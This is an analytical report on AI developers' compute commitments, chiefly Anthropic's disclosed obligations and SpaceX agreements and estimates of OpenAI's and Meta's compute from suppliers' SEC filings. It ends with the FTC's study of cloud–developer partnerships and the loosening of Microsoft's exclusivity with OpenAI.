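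Anthropic can probably pay for its compute in the near term. The 10 November amendment puts its total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. At $83 each, the 801 million shares it planned to sell would raise about $66.5 billion more before fees. Over the next year, late delivery is therefore a bigger threat to Anthropic's compute than nonpayment.

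Payments after that depend much more on Anthropic's growth. The company expects $451.6 billion of the obligations to fall due before the end of 2030, and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. That lowers the risk of default, but how much depends on how accurately the company has estimated the 10th percentile.

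The $70.7 billion is also the most useful part of the total for a short-term forecast. It averages $17.7 billion a quarter, while Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If suppliers deliver on time, existing contracts alone would nearly double Anthropic's quarterly spending. Its chip count may grow faster or slower than that, depending on how much of the new capacity is expensive short-term rental.

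### Conditions, leases and "up to" sums

A conditional commitment is weaker than a minimum because the capacity depends on something that hasn't happened yet or a party may end the contract early. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic classed about $213.8 billion of its obligations as conditional. Cape Fear Advisors report that $4.3 billion of this, or 2%, is expected to fall due by the end of September 2027. The 10 November amendment raised total obligations by $5.5 billion, so the conditional part may have changed.

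The $213.8 billion is part of the overall total. It does not appear to include the three minimums, which will probably cost far more than $4.3 billion in the year to September. It also can't include the SpaceX agreements in full, since at their full price they would use up $4.3 billion in about six weeks.

Some of the conditions are public:

- Nscale, a neocloud, has to use its "best efforts" to obtain financing.
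- $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another neocloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.
- Anthropic's commitment to the chip maker AMD depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms.

Anthropic can meet its side of these contracts and still get no compute if a lender, landlord or regulator turns the supplier down. The conditions also tend to fail together. If lenders became unwilling to finance data centres, Nscale and Lambda could both miss their targets at the same time. Treating the contracts as independent would therefore make the total look safer than it is.

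Anthropic is building up what it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power for dedicated data centres and Anthropic leases the chips inside. By the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the end of September, the figure was $451.2 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of these leases can end early or depend on the landlord getting money or permits.

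Even a firm lease may not include chips. In a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic says it secures data-centre space early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases last five. An analyst therefore can't convert the $451.2 billion to H100e by dividing by an hourly price, because part of the money pays for buildings and electricity that will serve several generations of chips.

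Sums and chip counts that begin with "up to" are maximums. In October 2025 Anthropic announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* that it would use "up to one million TPUs" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. The announcement gives no minimum number of chips, so the power figure is the better guide to what Anthropic expected.

A later TPU arrangement is even looser. Anthropic has committed to buy more capacity from Google and others for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion. The amount depends on how much the suppliers deliver, prices, and conditions for deployment. Anthropic leaves this amount out of its table of obligations.

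### Why the published totals differ

The totals in the October filing's table of obligations were blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves. Their results range from $475 billion to about $800 billion because they included different things.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the lower figure. It includes "at least $389.9 billion" for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The four amounts in the October version show where this comes from:

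$114.5 billion + $110.0 billion + $44.9 billion + $120.5 billion = $389.9 billion

The first three figures are minimums, but the $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a maximum, so "at least" is wrong for the sum. Contracts with other suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda, bring the total to $475 billion. Kahn also gives a wider total of up to $750 billion that includes chip leases. The article doesn't show the calculation, but adding $125.2 billion of rent on leased chips and the top estimate of $150 billion for later TPU capacity to the $475 billion gives about $750 billion.

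Forlini gets $542 billion to $567 billion by adding the same TPU estimate to $417 billion of other compute. The $417 billion is more likely to be the sum of many contracts, since it involves several providers and terms of one to 20 years, though the article describes it as a single deal signed on 31 December 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. That figure may come from adding the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June to Kahn's $475 billion, which gives $796 billion.

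The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers a period before the share sale. AIStockWire separately counts $671.5 billion of signed contracts at face value, including "up to" sums, but lists data-centre leases in another table. A cloud company often leases a building and resells the capacity inside, so adding both contracts could count the same money twice.

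AIStockWire also marks $218 billion of Anthropic's contracts as partly cancellable. That is close to Anthropic's own figure of $213.8 billion for conditional obligations, but the two measure different things. AIStockWire's total probably includes the SpaceX agreements, which Anthropic's figure cannot include in full.

Estimates can differ even for a single supplier. In May, The Information reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years (relayed in Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity*, 2026). The minimum in the filing is $121.3 billion over more than seven years. Zinner cautions that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. Adding the later TPU capacity doesn't reconcile them, because that brings the total to at least $246 billion.

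Anthropic's prospectus also doesn't name every supplier. It omits Akamai, a company best known for delivering web content, which has disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so most of its cancellation terms are unknown.

### SpaceX: fast capacity with a short guarantee

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are almost the opposite of its three large minimums. Anthropic could start using SpaceX's chips within weeks because they were already running, but either company can end the agreements at short notice.

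The terms of Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX have changed a great deal since the spring. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) comes from the original $1.25 billion a month over three years. SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that either party could give 90 days' notice of termination after the first three months. If either had given notice as soon as possible, the agreements could have ended by early November, after about six months.

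Anthropic's S-1 describes a larger arrangement, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with the earlier one. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. The total across two agreements is up to $120.5 billion, over terms that extend into 2029. Neither party can cancel the first agreement until January 2027 or the second until March 2027. After those dates, either party can cancel with 90 days' notice.

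The guaranteed part is much smaller than the headline figure of $120.5 billion. The two agreements could end as early as 1 April and 30 May if their initial periods end on the first day of January and March respectively, or 1 May and 29 June if they end on the last day of those months. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how the monthly fee is split between the agreements or what it pays during the ramp in October and November. Given these uncertainties, the payments from October onwards that neither side can now avoid total between $15 billion and $28 billion, or 12% to 23% of the headline figure.

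The price gives a rough idea of how many chips are involved. In June, $1.25 billion a month paid for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 of these, equivalent to 276,000 H100e. If the other 95,000 are Blackwells at Colossus 2, the total is about 516,000 H100e, or $3.30 per H100e-hour. At that price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.3 million H100e, compared with about 940,000 at the $4.50 that Google appears to be paying SpaceX. By this estimate, Anthropic will soon be renting roughly as much compute from SpaceX as it had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

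The lower price may also raise the estimate of Anthropic's fleet in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that quarter, and SpaceX reported about $5.03 billion in revenue from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic. If nearly all the short-term compute came from SpaceX at $3.30 per H100e-hour, it amounted to about 690,000 H100e instead of 500,000, and Anthropic's average fleet was closer to 2.2 million H100e than 2 million.

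Anthropic has told investors it intends to replace its costlier short-term compute with long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first. That would do little harm to Anthropic's training, because it can wait until the replacement is running.

An exit by SpaceX would be more damaging. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The company had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic and so it didn't have to publish the agreements.

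On the other hand, Customer B supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. If that is Anthropic, SpaceX would need to find another buyer for a very large block of chips or lose much of its income. The two companies have also moved the first possible date for notice from August 2026 to January 2027, so they have so far extended the arrangement. They may be more likely to use the exit clause to renegotiate the price than to end the contract. SpaceX can threaten to leave unless Anthropic pays more if compute is still scarce in 2027, and Anthropic can threaten to leave unless it gets a lower price if compute is plentiful.

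SpaceX's right to give notice also limits how far ahead Anthropic can plan. The notice period protects a 90-day run already under way, but not one planned for next quarter. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each quarter of 2027 that SpaceX gives notice. Notice in any of the first three quarters would end Anthropic's access to the chips by about the start of 2028, so the chance that it still has them then is 0.95³, or 86%. The chips would count towards Anthropic's dependable compute for that date if the required probability is 80%, but not if it is 90%.

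### What could end before its replacement arrives

Anthropic's fast capacity may end in the spring of 2027, while most of its conditional capacity arrives after September.

| Date | Capacity that starts or grows | Capacity that could end |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Period of the Microsoft minimum begins | |
| December 2026 | SpaceX completes delivery, if on schedule | |
| January 2027 | | Either party may give notice on the first SpaceX agreement |
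| March 2027 | | Either party may give notice on the second SpaceX agreement |
| April to early May 2027 | | First SpaceX agreement, at the earliest |
| End of May to end of June 2027 | | Second SpaceX agreement, at the earliest |
| To end of September 2027 | $4.3 billion of conditional commitments | |
| After September 2027 | The other $209.5 billion of conditional commitments | |
| 2028–2031 | Additional TPU capacity | |

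Anthropic would still have most of its contracted compute if SpaceX withdrew. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's payments under longer-term, committed contracts at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, including leases that had not yet started. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 3.5 million H100e, compared with 0.9 to 1.3 million from SpaceX. Anthropic would therefore lose between a fifth and just over a quarter of its contracted compute.

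The loss could be larger. Some of the $45.8 billion pays for buildings and power, and the new capacity will arrive gradually, so less of it will be running in April than in September. A delay at Google, Amazon or Microsoft in the same months would add to the loss. The worst period for Anthropic is therefore likely to be the second and third quarters of 2027, when SpaceX's capacity could already be gone and little of the conditional capacity will have opened.

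### Grading the contracts

The table below grades Anthropic's contracts by how far an outsider can rely on the capacity. "Firm" means Anthropic must pay the minimum and can leave only if the supplier fails to perform. Even firm capacity may arrive late, and outsiders can't check because the delivery schedules are secret. Suppliers may also have termination rights that public accounts of the contracts don't cover. "Conditional" means the capacity still depends on financing, a building, a permit or unsettled terms. "Planned" means Anthropic has only estimated the amount. Some of the sums overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

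| Contract | Reported sum | Dates | What could stop or delay the capacity | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Late delivery; a serious breach by Amazon | Firm |
| Google, main contract | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | Late delivery; a serious breach by Google | Firm |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 – mid-2033 | As above; Anthropic may also cancel undelivered tranches | Firm once delivered |
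| SpaceX, first agreement | Part of up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either party from January 2027 | Firm to April 2027, then weak |
| SpaceX, second agreement | Part of up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either party from March 2027 | Firm to late May 2027, then weak |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Exit terms unclear | Ungraded |
| Leases not yet started | $451.2 billion | Some power terms run 20 years | Landlords' financing and permits; chips not yet ordered | Mixed |
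| Lambda, conditional part | $34.9 billion | Mostly after September 2027 | Lambda fails to secure its facility lease | Conditional |
| Nscale | Probably part of the $213.8 billion | Mostly after September 2027 | Nscale fails to obtain financing | Conditional |
| AMD | Probably part of the $213.8 billion | Mostly after September 2027 | Pricing, financing and capacity terms | Conditional |
| Additional TPU capacity | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028–2031 | Amount delivered, prices and deployment conditions | Planned |

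## What do suppliers' accounts reveal about developers that publish none?

OpenAI probably had more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, but outsiders know much less about its contracts than about Anthropic's. In June 2026 it confidentially filed draft paperwork for a share offering, which the public can't read (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026), and OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). American rules require a company to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it begins marketing the shares, so OpenAI's contracts may stay private until a few weeks before the listing.

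Until then, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's suppliers. Most are publicly traded and must file quarterly and annual reports (Forms 10-Q and 10-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

### Remaining performance obligations

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are contracted revenue that a supplier has not yet earned. If a customer signs a five-year contract for $10 billion and uses $1 billion of compute in the first year, the supplier's RPO from that contract falls to $9 billion.

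CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter gives RPO (contracted revenue not yet recognized) of $98.8 billion at the end of March. The company expects to earn 36% of this in the first two years, 39% in the next two, and the rest in the three years after that. This is about $17.8 billion a year until March 2028, then $19.3 billion a year until March 2030, then $8.2 billion a year until March 2033. CoreWeave's revenue for the quarter was $2.078 billion, or $8.3 billion at an annual rate, so its existing contracts alone would more than double its revenue if it delivered on time. The yearly figure falls after March 2030 because the contracts signed so far run out, which doesn't imply that customers plan to use less compute.

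CoreWeave already reduces its RPO by its estimates of refunds for poor service, revenue lost to late delivery, and capacity it may resell to someone else. An analyst who also subtracts an allowance for typical delays will therefore count part of the delay twice. CoreWeave doesn't disclose the size of the reduction.

RPO leaves out compute that customers buy on demand, without a commitment. This omission matters little at CoreWeave, where committed contracts brought in 98% of revenue. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" in August (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*), so little was left to buy on demand.

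RPO can also provide clues about a contract's cancellation terms. Accounting rules let a supplier count only revenue that it has an enforceable right to earn. If a customer can leave on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, revenue beyond the notice period generally doesn't count. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, worth up to $120.5 billion, should therefore add much less than that to SpaceX's RPO. When a contract does appear in RPO at close to its full value, the customer probably can't leave without paying a substantial penalty, though the supplier may still deliver late.

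The main weakness of remaining performance obligations (RPO) is that suppliers usually publish one total for all their customers. To estimate a single developer's share, an analyst needs either a breakdown from the supplier or a sudden jump in the total.

### OpenAI's known contracts

Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or $281 billion, of its $625 billion in commercial remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized). Three months earlier, the two companies had announced that OpenAI would buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The other $31 billion or so is probably what remained of earlier contracts.

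The figure may be out of date. Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, has since agreed to let OpenAI license its models to other cloud companies, according to *OpenAI joins IPO race with confidential filing*.

Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion at the end of August, an increase of $317 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, and OpenAI later gave a similar figure. Oracle said that three customers had signed its large contracts that quarter. If the whole OpenAI contract entered RPO that quarter, it accounted for nearly all of the increase, and the other two customers' contracts were small by comparison.

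The table shows how firmly each of OpenAI's main contracts is documented. A "filed" sum appears in the supplier's report to the SEC, and the supplier is legally liable if the sum is misleading. An "announced" sum comes from one of the parties, often in a press release, and a "reported" sum comes from journalists.

| Supplier | Sum | Evidence | Period | Cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Reported, then announced | About five years | Unknown |
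| Microsoft | $250 billion on top of earlier contracts | Announced | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Amazon | $38 billion, then another $100 billion | Announced | Seven years; eight years | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | About $22 billion | Filed | Part of it runs to May 2031 | Unknown |

Even a sum reported in a supplier's filing can be a maximum. CoreWeave wrote in its annual report for 2025 (transcribed in *Wiki/Primary documents*) that OpenAI had committed to pay it "up to approximately $6.5 billion" under one agreement.

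The Oracle contract is the largest and one of the furthest from delivery. Spread evenly, it comes to $60 billion a year. At $1.50 an hour, that would rent about 4.6 million H100e, more than two and a half times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI lists Oracle's Abilene site as the only Stargate campus in operation, and it had about 510,000 H100e in May 2026.

The contracts in the table total about $710 billion, close to the $750 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute through 2030, a forecast that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays from The Information. The match doesn't confirm either number, because the forecast can include compute that OpenAI hasn't contracted for yet, and the Amazon contracts run past 2030. Parekh also compares the $750 billion with Anthropic's $517 billion as "dollars committed", but OpenAI's figure is a spending plan, while Anthropic's is a tally of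 announced deals. OpenAI had forecast $665 billion earlier in the year, and it can revise its forecast again without breaking any contract.

### A ceiling on Meta's payments to CoreWeave

American companies must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of their revenue, though they don't have to name it. CoreWeave identifies these customers by letter. Its first-quarter report gives the following shares, which convert easily to dollars:

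| Customer | Share of revenue | Revenue in the quarter | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $935 million | $3.7 billion |
| B | 20% | $416 million | $1.7 billion |
| Any other customer | Under 10% | Under $208 million | Under $831 million |

Epoch AI uses this note to estimate how much compute Meta was renting. It assumes that Customer A is Microsoft and Customer B is OpenAI. Meta must then account for less than 10% of CoreWeave's annual revenue, which Epoch AI rounds to $8 billion, so Meta was paying at most about $800 million a year. Meta's main contract with CoreWeave, worth $14.2 billion through 2031, averages about $2.3 billion a year, so at most about a third of it was in use.

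The first identification, of Customer A as Microsoft, is secure. Customer A provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2025, or about $707 million. That alone was more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue for all of 2025, which was less than $6 billion, and Microsoft was the only customer above 10% that year.

Customer B is harder to identify, but it is more likely to be OpenAI than Meta. OpenAI signed earlier and for more money, and CoreWeave's chief executive had said that Meta's capacity would come online during 2026. If Meta were Customer B, OpenAI would have been paying less than $831 million a year on contracts that average around $4 billion a year, a year after it signed the first of them. Meta is still possible, because $1.7 billion a year is less than the full rate of its contract. An analyst who doesn't want to rule it out can use Customer B's $1.7 billion a year as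 a safer ceiling for Meta.

The ceiling also applies only to the average over the quarter. If Meta's entire contract had started on 1 March, one month at the full rate would have cost about $190 million, still under the $208 million ceiling. Meta could therefore have been using all the contracted capacity by the end of March without appearing in the note, although a gradual start is more likely.

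To turn the ceiling into chips, divide by the lowest plausible price, because a low price gives the most chips. Epoch AI assumes that Meta pays between $1.20 and $1.50 per H100e-hour:

$831 million ÷ ($1.20 × 8,760) ≈ 79,000 H100e

Meta Superintelligence Labs had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so CoreWeave was adding less than 8% to that on average. We can't tell from the note how much Meta rents from Google, Oracle or Nebius.

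The amounts customers owe CoreWeave may show which of them are about to receive computing capacity. At the end of March, Customer C owed about $466 million, or 22% of the money due to CoreWeave. It provided less than 10% of the quarter's revenue, so it owed more than twice the most it can have contributed. CoreWeave bills some customers before it provides the service, so Customer C may have been about to receive a large block of capacity. Customer C could be Meta, but CoreWeave doesn't identify it.

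The amount a customer can pay while staying below 10% of CoreWeave's revenue rises as CoreWeave grows. Revenue reached $3.661 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). At that rate, the limit is about $1.46 billion a year. Analysts also have to identify the customers again each quarter, because CoreWeave warns that the letters it uses to label them may change between reports.

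### Why the method fails for the largest suppliers

A customer can spend a great deal with a hyperscaler without reaching 10% of its revenue. The table estimates the most a customer could pay each supplier before the rule applied, and how much compute that would rent at $1.50 per H100e-hour. The revenue figures for the three hyperscalers and Akamai are derived from Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of Anthropic's contracts with each supplier's revenue.

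| Supplier | Approximate yearly revenue | 10% of revenue | Compute it would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | $4.3 billion | $0.4 billion | 32,000 H100e |
| CoreWeave (first quarter, annual rate) | $8.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 63,000 H100e |
| Microsoft | $320 billion | $32 billion | 2.4 million H100e |
| Alphabet | $400 billion | $40 billion | 3.1 million H100e |
| Amazon | $730 billion | $73 billion | 5.6 million H100e |

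OpenAI could have paid its entire 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion to Microsoft and still been far below the threshold at which Microsoft must disclose a major customer. A missing customer-concentration note in a hyperscaler's accounts is therefore almost no guide to how much compute a developer rents.

The rule is much more useful for smaller suppliers. If SpaceX's "Customer B" is Anthropic, an analyst could have estimated Anthropic's short-term compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 quite well from SpaceX's accounts alone, because the two companies' figures nearly match.

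### Related-party notes

Companies must also describe their dealings with related parties, which include directors, major shareholders and others with significant influence over them. Many developers have financial ties to their suppliers, but a developer may not count as a related party even when the tie is worth a large sum.

CoreWeave's first-quarter related-party note lists no AI developer. It covers Magnetar, an investment firm that stopped being a related party in March 2025, after it had given up its board seat and held less than 10% of the votes. That month, CoreWeave gave shares worth $350 million to a "strategic customer" that had signed a contract for AI infrastructure. The customer is clearly OpenAI, because CoreWeave had already announced that OpenAI would receive $350 million of its shares. OpenAI's holding was only about 2% of CoreWeave, too small to make it a related party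 by itself.

Anthropic's prospectus has a similar gap. It defines principal shareholders by their voting shares, but Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as a result, the prospectus describes Anthropic's largest relationships outside the sections meant for related parties. Analysts should search the whole document, including the notes on revenue, investments and share issues.

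### What Anthropic's partners disclosed

Anthropic makes it possible to test how much suppliers' filings miss, because it has now published its own account. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 10 November, with everything its partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. They counted each relationship separately, so Google's investment and its cloud contract are two ties. They found eighteen:

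| Where the tie is named | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In both sides' filings | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only in Anthropic's prospectus | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only in the partner's filings | 4 | Akamai |
| In neither | 2 | CoreWeave, a lessor that issued a warrant |

An analyst who had only the partners' filings would have found only eight of the eighteen ties by name. Alphabet and Microsoft, for example, account for $166.2 billion (60%) of Anthropic's $276.2 billion in minimum cloud commitments, but don't name Anthropic in any of their 2026 filings.

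Suppliers were generally more likely to name a customer when the contract was large relative to their revenue. Akamai, for instance, described its agreement as "no longer immaterial". Amazon is the exception, since it names Anthropic although the contract is small relative to its revenue. This part of the comparison covers only seven suppliers, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Whether a supplier names a developer also depends on the type of document. Broadcom named Anthropic in an April Form 8-K, which companies file when something important happens, but called it only "our customer" in its quarterly report. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus and later called it "Customer B". Of the four partners in the first row, only Amazon names Anthropic in its latest regular report. Someone who read only the most recent quarterly reports would therefore miss ties that the same companies had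 already disclosed.

The count also depends on which dates and documents Cape Fear Advisors included. Nvidia named Anthropic in a quarterly report in November 2025, just before the search period began. CoreWeave mentions its Anthropic contract in press releases and an investor presentation, which don't count as filings in the comparison.

Partners' filings probably reveal more about OpenAI than about a smaller private developer that rents mainly from Google or Microsoft. Microsoft has published OpenAI's share of its remaining performance obligations, and CoreWeave names OpenAI in its filings. A prospectus from OpenAI won't make suppliers' filings redundant, since Anthropic's prospectus left out four ties that its partners disclosed, including the Akamai contract.

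Even when both companies disclose a tie, their figures can differ. On 30 September, Amazon valued its Anthropic convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because the holder and the issuer measure value differently, but Cape Fear Advisors could not explain a gap of $15.7 billion. Contract prices depend less on judgement than note valuations do, though RPO also depends partly on the supplier's estimates.

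### Counting the same compute twice

Adding up suppliers' accounts can easily count the same chips twice, because one cloud company often rents from another. Microsoft was paying CoreWeave about $3.7 billion a year in early 2026, enough for roughly 285,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour. If Microsoft used those chips to serve OpenAI, they would contribute to both CoreWeave's revenue from Microsoft and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Counting only the contracts that OpenAI signed itself avoids this. Microsoft's contract with CoreWeave is still evidence of whether Microsoft can deliver the compute.

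Different measures of the same contracts cause a similar problem. CoreWeave publishes a "revenue backlog", which a company release on Business Wire (2025) defines as RPO plus other revenue it expects from committed contracts. The backlog was $104 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $132.5 billion in the third. Adding RPO to it would count most of the contracts twice, and comparing it with another company's RPO would make CoreWeave look larger than it is. Similarly, Microsoft's $281 billion of RPO from OpenAI probably includes the $250 billion announced in October 2025.

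Contract extensions can also be counted twice. Amazon and OpenAI expanded their $38 billion agreement by $100 billion, so a press report that gives a total of $138 billion already includes both amounts.

Finally, some contracted chips are already running. OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 includes about 250,000 at Abilene, so adding all of Oracle's contracted capacity to that fleet would count the Abilene chips twice. It is safer to start from the fleet on a known date, add only the capacity that suppliers deliver afterwards, and subtract capacity whose contracts end.

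## Does money from a cloud or chip company bring compute with it?

A strategic investor both invests in a developer and does business with it. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which all sell AI chips or access to them, have each invested in OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Outsiders who can't read a developer's contracts may judge its access to compute by its investors instead, assuming that a cloud company will make sure a developer it partly owns gets compute.

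An investment is useful in a forecast only if it adds to what an analyst already knows. Developers with a lot of revenue and cash tend to attract both investors and chips. If that fully explains the link between investment and compute, knowing who invested in a developer won't improve an estimate of its compute once the analyst knows its size and contracts.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

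The best evidence on the early investments comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer-protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, using its section 6(b) power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied contracts and internal documents until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

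The staff gave these publicly reported sums for the three partnerships:

| Partnership | Invested in the developer | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had therefore promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and conclude that the cloud companies were largely investing by providing computing. Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One cloud company said publicly, however, that separate teams handled the two.

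Most of the other rights in these deals belonged to the investor. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and all three partnerships reportedly gave the cloud company a share of revenue from the developer's models. At least one cloud company could advise its developer's management, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

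Exclusivity also mainly protected the investor. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019. One partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model itself until it was on the partner's cloud. An analyst can use terms like these to see where a developer must buy compute or sell its models, but they don't oblige the cloud company to supply any particular number of chips.

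Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use and said in 2020 that it was one of the five most powerful publicly known. Some of the discounts that cloud companies gave their AI partners were much larger than those they advertised. However, the FTC did not study the discounts that other big customers negotiate privately, so these may have been ordinary bulk discounts.

The documents on scarce chips support the same conclusion, because in each one customers got chips through their size or willingness to commit. An employee of one cloud company complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" on steep discounts. A cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. That year a developer told reporters that it was impossible to get AI servers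 without an existing contract or payment in advance. Money from a cloud or chip company can help a customer grow or commit, but so can money from any other source.

The study can't separate these explanations because the FTC asked for documents only from companies in the three largest partnerships, not from developers that rented chips without a strategic investor. The agency also had to protect trade secrets, so many findings refer to "at least one" partnership, and outsiders often can't tell which developer had which right.

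### The commissioners' statements

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but they disagreed about its last main section, in which staff list possible effects on competition. One is that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to compute to favour its partner.

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its press release that the partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, praised the study's account of how the partnerships work but called its section on their effects speculation. He thought the study was too quick and too narrow to support broad conclusions, and said readers should skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these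 concerns but also valued the detail about the deals.

For forecasting, Ferguson's objection is a good one. The documents show that some cloud companies were short of chips and that large customers got many of them. They don't show a cloud company turning away a developer because the company had invested in that developer's rival. Staff themselves wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the scope of their report.

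### Microsoft and OpenAI

The FTC collected its evidence before the largest changes in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership. Over the following 18 months, OpenAI became free to buy compute from anyone while Microsoft remained one of its largest shareholders.

| Date | Where OpenAI could get compute | Microsoft's financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Microsoft was the exclusive cloud provider | $13.75 billion invested by late 2024 |
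| January 2025 | Microsoft could claim new capacity first; OpenAI could also build its own, mainly for research and training | Major investor |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | About 27% of the company, valued at $135 billion |
| April 2026 | Any supplier, with Microsoft still the "primary" cloud partner | Major shareholder; capped revenue share until 2030 |

OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft had become a constraint. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders were saying that Microsoft wasn't supplying servers fast enough, according to an article in The Information that the FTC cites. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had given up exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it to another supplier.

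That right ended when OpenAI restructured in October and agreed to the $250 billion Azure contract. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to sales of its models through an API, which lets other companies' software call them (Microsoft, 2025). Both were to last until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The deal also allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners.

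Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusivity in April (Microsoft, 2026). Its licence to OpenAI's technology still runs to 2032, but OpenAI can license it to others and sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue from reselling OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

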